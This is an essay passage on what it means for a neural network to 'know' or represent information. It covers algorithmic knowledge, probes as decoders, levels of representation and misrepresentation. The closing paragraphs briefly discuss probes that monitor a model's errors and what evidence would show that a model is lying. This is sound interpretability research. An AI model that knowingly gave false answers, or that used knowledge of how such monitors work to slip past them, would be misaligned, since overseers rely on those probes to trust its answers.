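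Halpern and colleagues require the algorithm an agent uses to answer questions to be part of the agent's state. If it were enough for some available algorithm to give the right answer, an agent would count as knowing the answer to every yes-or-no question. One algorithm could always output "Yes" and another always "No", and the agent could run either. One of them would be right, even if the agent didn't know which to use.

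The same objection applies to a probe. A researcher uses labelled examples to select it from a large family, and the network has neither the labels nor the selected weights. A successful probe shows that a suitable decoder exists, but algorithmic knowledge requires the network to have one. This standard favours using the network's own later layers, with their learned weights, as the decoder. It is stricter than the architectural bottleneck principle, which lets researchers train new weights.

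It also allows for gaps in reasoning. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* points out that an agent can explicitly know φ and that φ implies ψ without explicitly knowing ψ. Some language models have similar gaps. They can name the performer of "Imagine" and, asked separately, that performer's spouse, but they fail when asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" in a single question. Standard epistemic logic would count the combined fact as known.

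### When the algorithm is wrong

An algorithm can output "Yes" when the statement is false. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that their definition therefore describes belief unless the algorithm is sound. A sound algorithm outputs "Yes" only when the agent has implicit knowledge of the statement, and "No" only when the agent lacks it.

Qwen3-0.6B judged all 1,200 conclusions valid when only half were. Without the soundness condition, it would have algorithmic knowledge that all of them were valid, but the condition would leave it with no algorithmic knowledge, even about the 600 it got right. An algorithm that always outputs "?" is sound but provides no knowledge.

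Halpern and colleagues allow a restricted version of soundness that covers only certain statements and data. This is more practical for language models, which nobody expects to be right about everything. A researcher could claim that a model knows the capitals of European countries after testing it on them, without claiming anything about its knowledge of spouses. But a model that is right 97% of the time would still fail a test of perfect soundness, so researchers would have to choose an acceptable error rate.

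A different worry is that omniscience could return. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) suggests interpreting some questions about knowledge as being about whether someone has an internal algorithm that can answer a large set of questions in a reasonable time. It then notes that we may be tempted to add rules, such as that anyone who can efficiently compute f(x) and g(x) can also efficiently compute their sum. If we apply such rules without limit, we may end up with an agent who can efficiently compute anything.

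Counting the steps prevents this. Suppose the limit is 100 steps, and f, g and h take 40 each. Adding f and g takes 81 steps, including the addition, which is within the limit, but adding all three takes 122, which exceeds it. A network with a fixed number of layers has a limit of this kind.

Halpern and colleagues avoid the problem by imposing no such rules. They accept that algorithmic knowledge therefore has no interesting general properties unless one restricts the algorithms. Their theory lets researchers represent the network's procedure, but researchers still have to find out what that procedure is.

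### Which procedures belong to the network?

Finding the procedure is hard because what a language model can compute depends on how many passes it gets through its layers. It gets one pass if it has to reply with a single token, and another for every extra token if it can write out its working. It might fail to find a divisor of 8,633 in one pass, yet find one by writing down 24 divisions. Halpern and colleagues treat a local algorithm as finishing within one round of activity, and they split longer computations over several successive states. Each pass through a model can be treated as a round, so a claim about what the model knows should state how many rounds it is allowed.

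Back-patching raises the same issue within a single token. It let models use their own weights to answer questions they had previously got wrong, but the researchers supplied the extra pass and chose where to start it. Whether the models already knew the answers depends on whether that rearranged computation counts as their own.

The standard can also be too strict about information that has no use yet. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person who has memorised the sound of a foreign phrase without knowing what it means. The memory is of little use when the person hears the language spoken, but it becomes useful as they learn the language. They conclude that a standard based on present use is unsuitable for studying such learning. Features in a language model that become useful only after further training pose the same difficulty. A defender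 of algorithmic knowledge can reply, surely rightly, that the person does not yet know what the phrase means. But the person does know something that will make the meaning easier to learn, and a researcher who wants to predict the effect of further training needs to measure this kind of knowledge.

### Matching the decoder to the question

On a third view, the right decoder depends on what the researcher wants to find out. Ivanova and colleagues list five goals and recommend a type of probe for each. For some goals, they recommend an encoder, which predicts activations from features, the reverse of what a decoder does.

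| Research question | Recommended probe |
|---|---|
| Can the activations predict a feature at all? | A decoder of any complexity |
| Which of two sets of features better matches the activations? | An encoder |
| Which activations should an intervention change? | A decoder or an encoder, of any complexity |
| Can later parts of the network easily use the feature? | A decoder that imitates those parts |
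| How does the network organise the feature? | A decoder or an encoder with a simple form |

An encoder can reveal a difference that decoders miss. If the sounds and grammar of a sentence are equally easy to decode from a layer, but features describing the sounds predict much more of the variation in its activations, then sound is closer to what the layer mainly represents. The comparison can mislead if one set of features is much more detailed than the other. A list of every letter in a sentence will almost certainly predict activations better than grammatical labels do, but that result gives little insight into the network.

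Baker and colleagues come from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, and they do not all agree on what a representation is. They distinguish three levels of claim. At Level 1, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use. At Level 3, the system must use the state. These levels correspond closely to the distinction between information that is present, extractable and used, but Level 2 adds relevance. For example, a rat's brain might encode the texture of a maze's walls in an easily decoded form. That information is usable but not useful for finding the way out, though it could become useful if the rat tried to climb the walls.

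Whether the retina meets Level 2 depends on the decoder. A linear decoder cannot identify objects from the retina's signals, so by that test their identity is not in a usable format. But the rest of a person's visual system is a complicated decoder that can identify objects from the same signals. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest one could say that the retina represents object identity for its owner but not for an eavesdropper with limited computing power. They compare it to an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for someone who has the key and can use it. A person can recognise faces using what the retina provides, but it would be an error to conclude from decoding its signals that the retina itself recognises faces.

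Under this approach, a claim becomes testable once the researcher names the information, the layer and the decoder family. If no decoder in the family can extract the information, the claim is false, though a claim about another format might still be true. Choosing the family in advance prevents a researcher whose probe fails from switching to a stronger one and saying that the question has changed. Without this safeguard, critics could object that the approach lets everyone be right. Baker and colleagues admit, however, that Level 2 provides no way to settle disagreements about which tasks or decoders are appropriate.

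Researchers may have one level in mind while they gather evidence for another. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which level they had in mind when thinking about representations and which they used in publications. Some thought at Level 3 but published at Level 2, and none published at a higher level than the one they had in mind. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests a risk that readers will take evidence of extractability for a claim about use, especially if the researcher also believes that claim.

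### Being able to be wrong

If a state represents something, it should be able to represent it wrongly. Jacqueline Harding includes this possibility among her criteria for representation in language models, but mutual information does not account for misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with glasses whose prisms flip the image that reaches the eyes. The wearer reaches left for an object on the right, even though the visual system carries as much information about the object's location as it would without the glasses.

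In the cabinet network, the activation *a* records whether the noun nearest the verb is plural. Suppose that singular and plural subjects are equally common, and that the sign of *a* matches the subject's number in 90% of ordinary sentences of each kind. The activation carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the subject. If *a* had the wrong sign in 90% of sentences, it would also carry 0.53 bits, because a decoder could reverse it. But later layers that produce a plural verb whenever *a* is positive would be right 90% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second.

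When the network reads "The keys to the cabinet", *a* is −1. At Level 1, one can say that *a* correctly represents the nearest noun, so there is no mistake. At Level 2, a researcher who takes the task to be choosing the verb can say that *a* misrepresents the subject as singular. At Level 3, an intervention can show that *a* caused the wrong verb. Baker and colleagues also describe misuse, in which the system handles good information badly. Misuse may be a better description of this network, whose later layers ignore *b*.

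Use alone does not determine what a state represents. In frogs, a part of the brain called the optic tectum responds to dark moving spots and triggers the attempt to catch them. Researchers have known this for decades but still disagree about whether it represents food or small moving objects. Similarly, we cannot tell from a successful intervention on *a* whether *a* means "the nearest noun is plural" or "use a plural verb". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* recommends testing what else each interpretation predicts, such as when and where an effect should appear and what should stay the same. For example, if *a* tracks the nearest noun, it should change when that noun changes from singular to plural, even if the verb has the same form in both cases.

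Alex Flint has also argued that knowledge is not just mutual information, and Baker and colleagues' examples help to show why. By a purely informational standard, a person's heart rate represents their anxiety and green leaves represent past sunlight, but nobody would say that a leaf knows about the sun. Even Level 3 falls short of knowledge as philosophers usually define it, because they require a true belief to be justified, for example, or to result from good reasoning. Baker and colleagues accept that a system could have representations at all three levels without having a mind or understanding anything.

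### Who is the user?

A state is usable only relative to a user, which Baker and colleagues define as whatever uses the representation to perform the task. In a neural network, the user could be the next layer, the whole network or someone outside it. The same activations can therefore support different claims, depending on the user. For example, when a bird pretends to be injured to lure a predator from its nest, the predator's representation of easy prey serves both the predator's hunt and the bird's defence of its young.

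In that example, the representation has the same content for both users. In other cases, an outside user gives it new content. Baker and colleagues mention that a security system could use brain recordings as a kind of signature to identify a person, ignoring whatever the brain activity originally represented. Similarly, a company can flag unreliable answers with a probe that predicts a model's errors by detecting difficult questions. The activations then serve as a warning for the company, even if the model never uses them as one.

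However, an outside user cannot always choose freely which signals to use. Brain–computer interfaces let a person or animal control a device with brain signals that need not move any muscles. Studies of macaques suggest that the patterns that work well are mostly ones the brain already produces regularly. Baker and colleagues infer that whether a signal is already in use may affect how usable it is for something new.

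A monitoring system only needs a probe that reliably separates true answers from false ones, wherever the probe gets its information. To accuse a model of lying, researchers also need evidence that the model's own computation could use that information, because the accusation implies that the model itself knew its answer was false.
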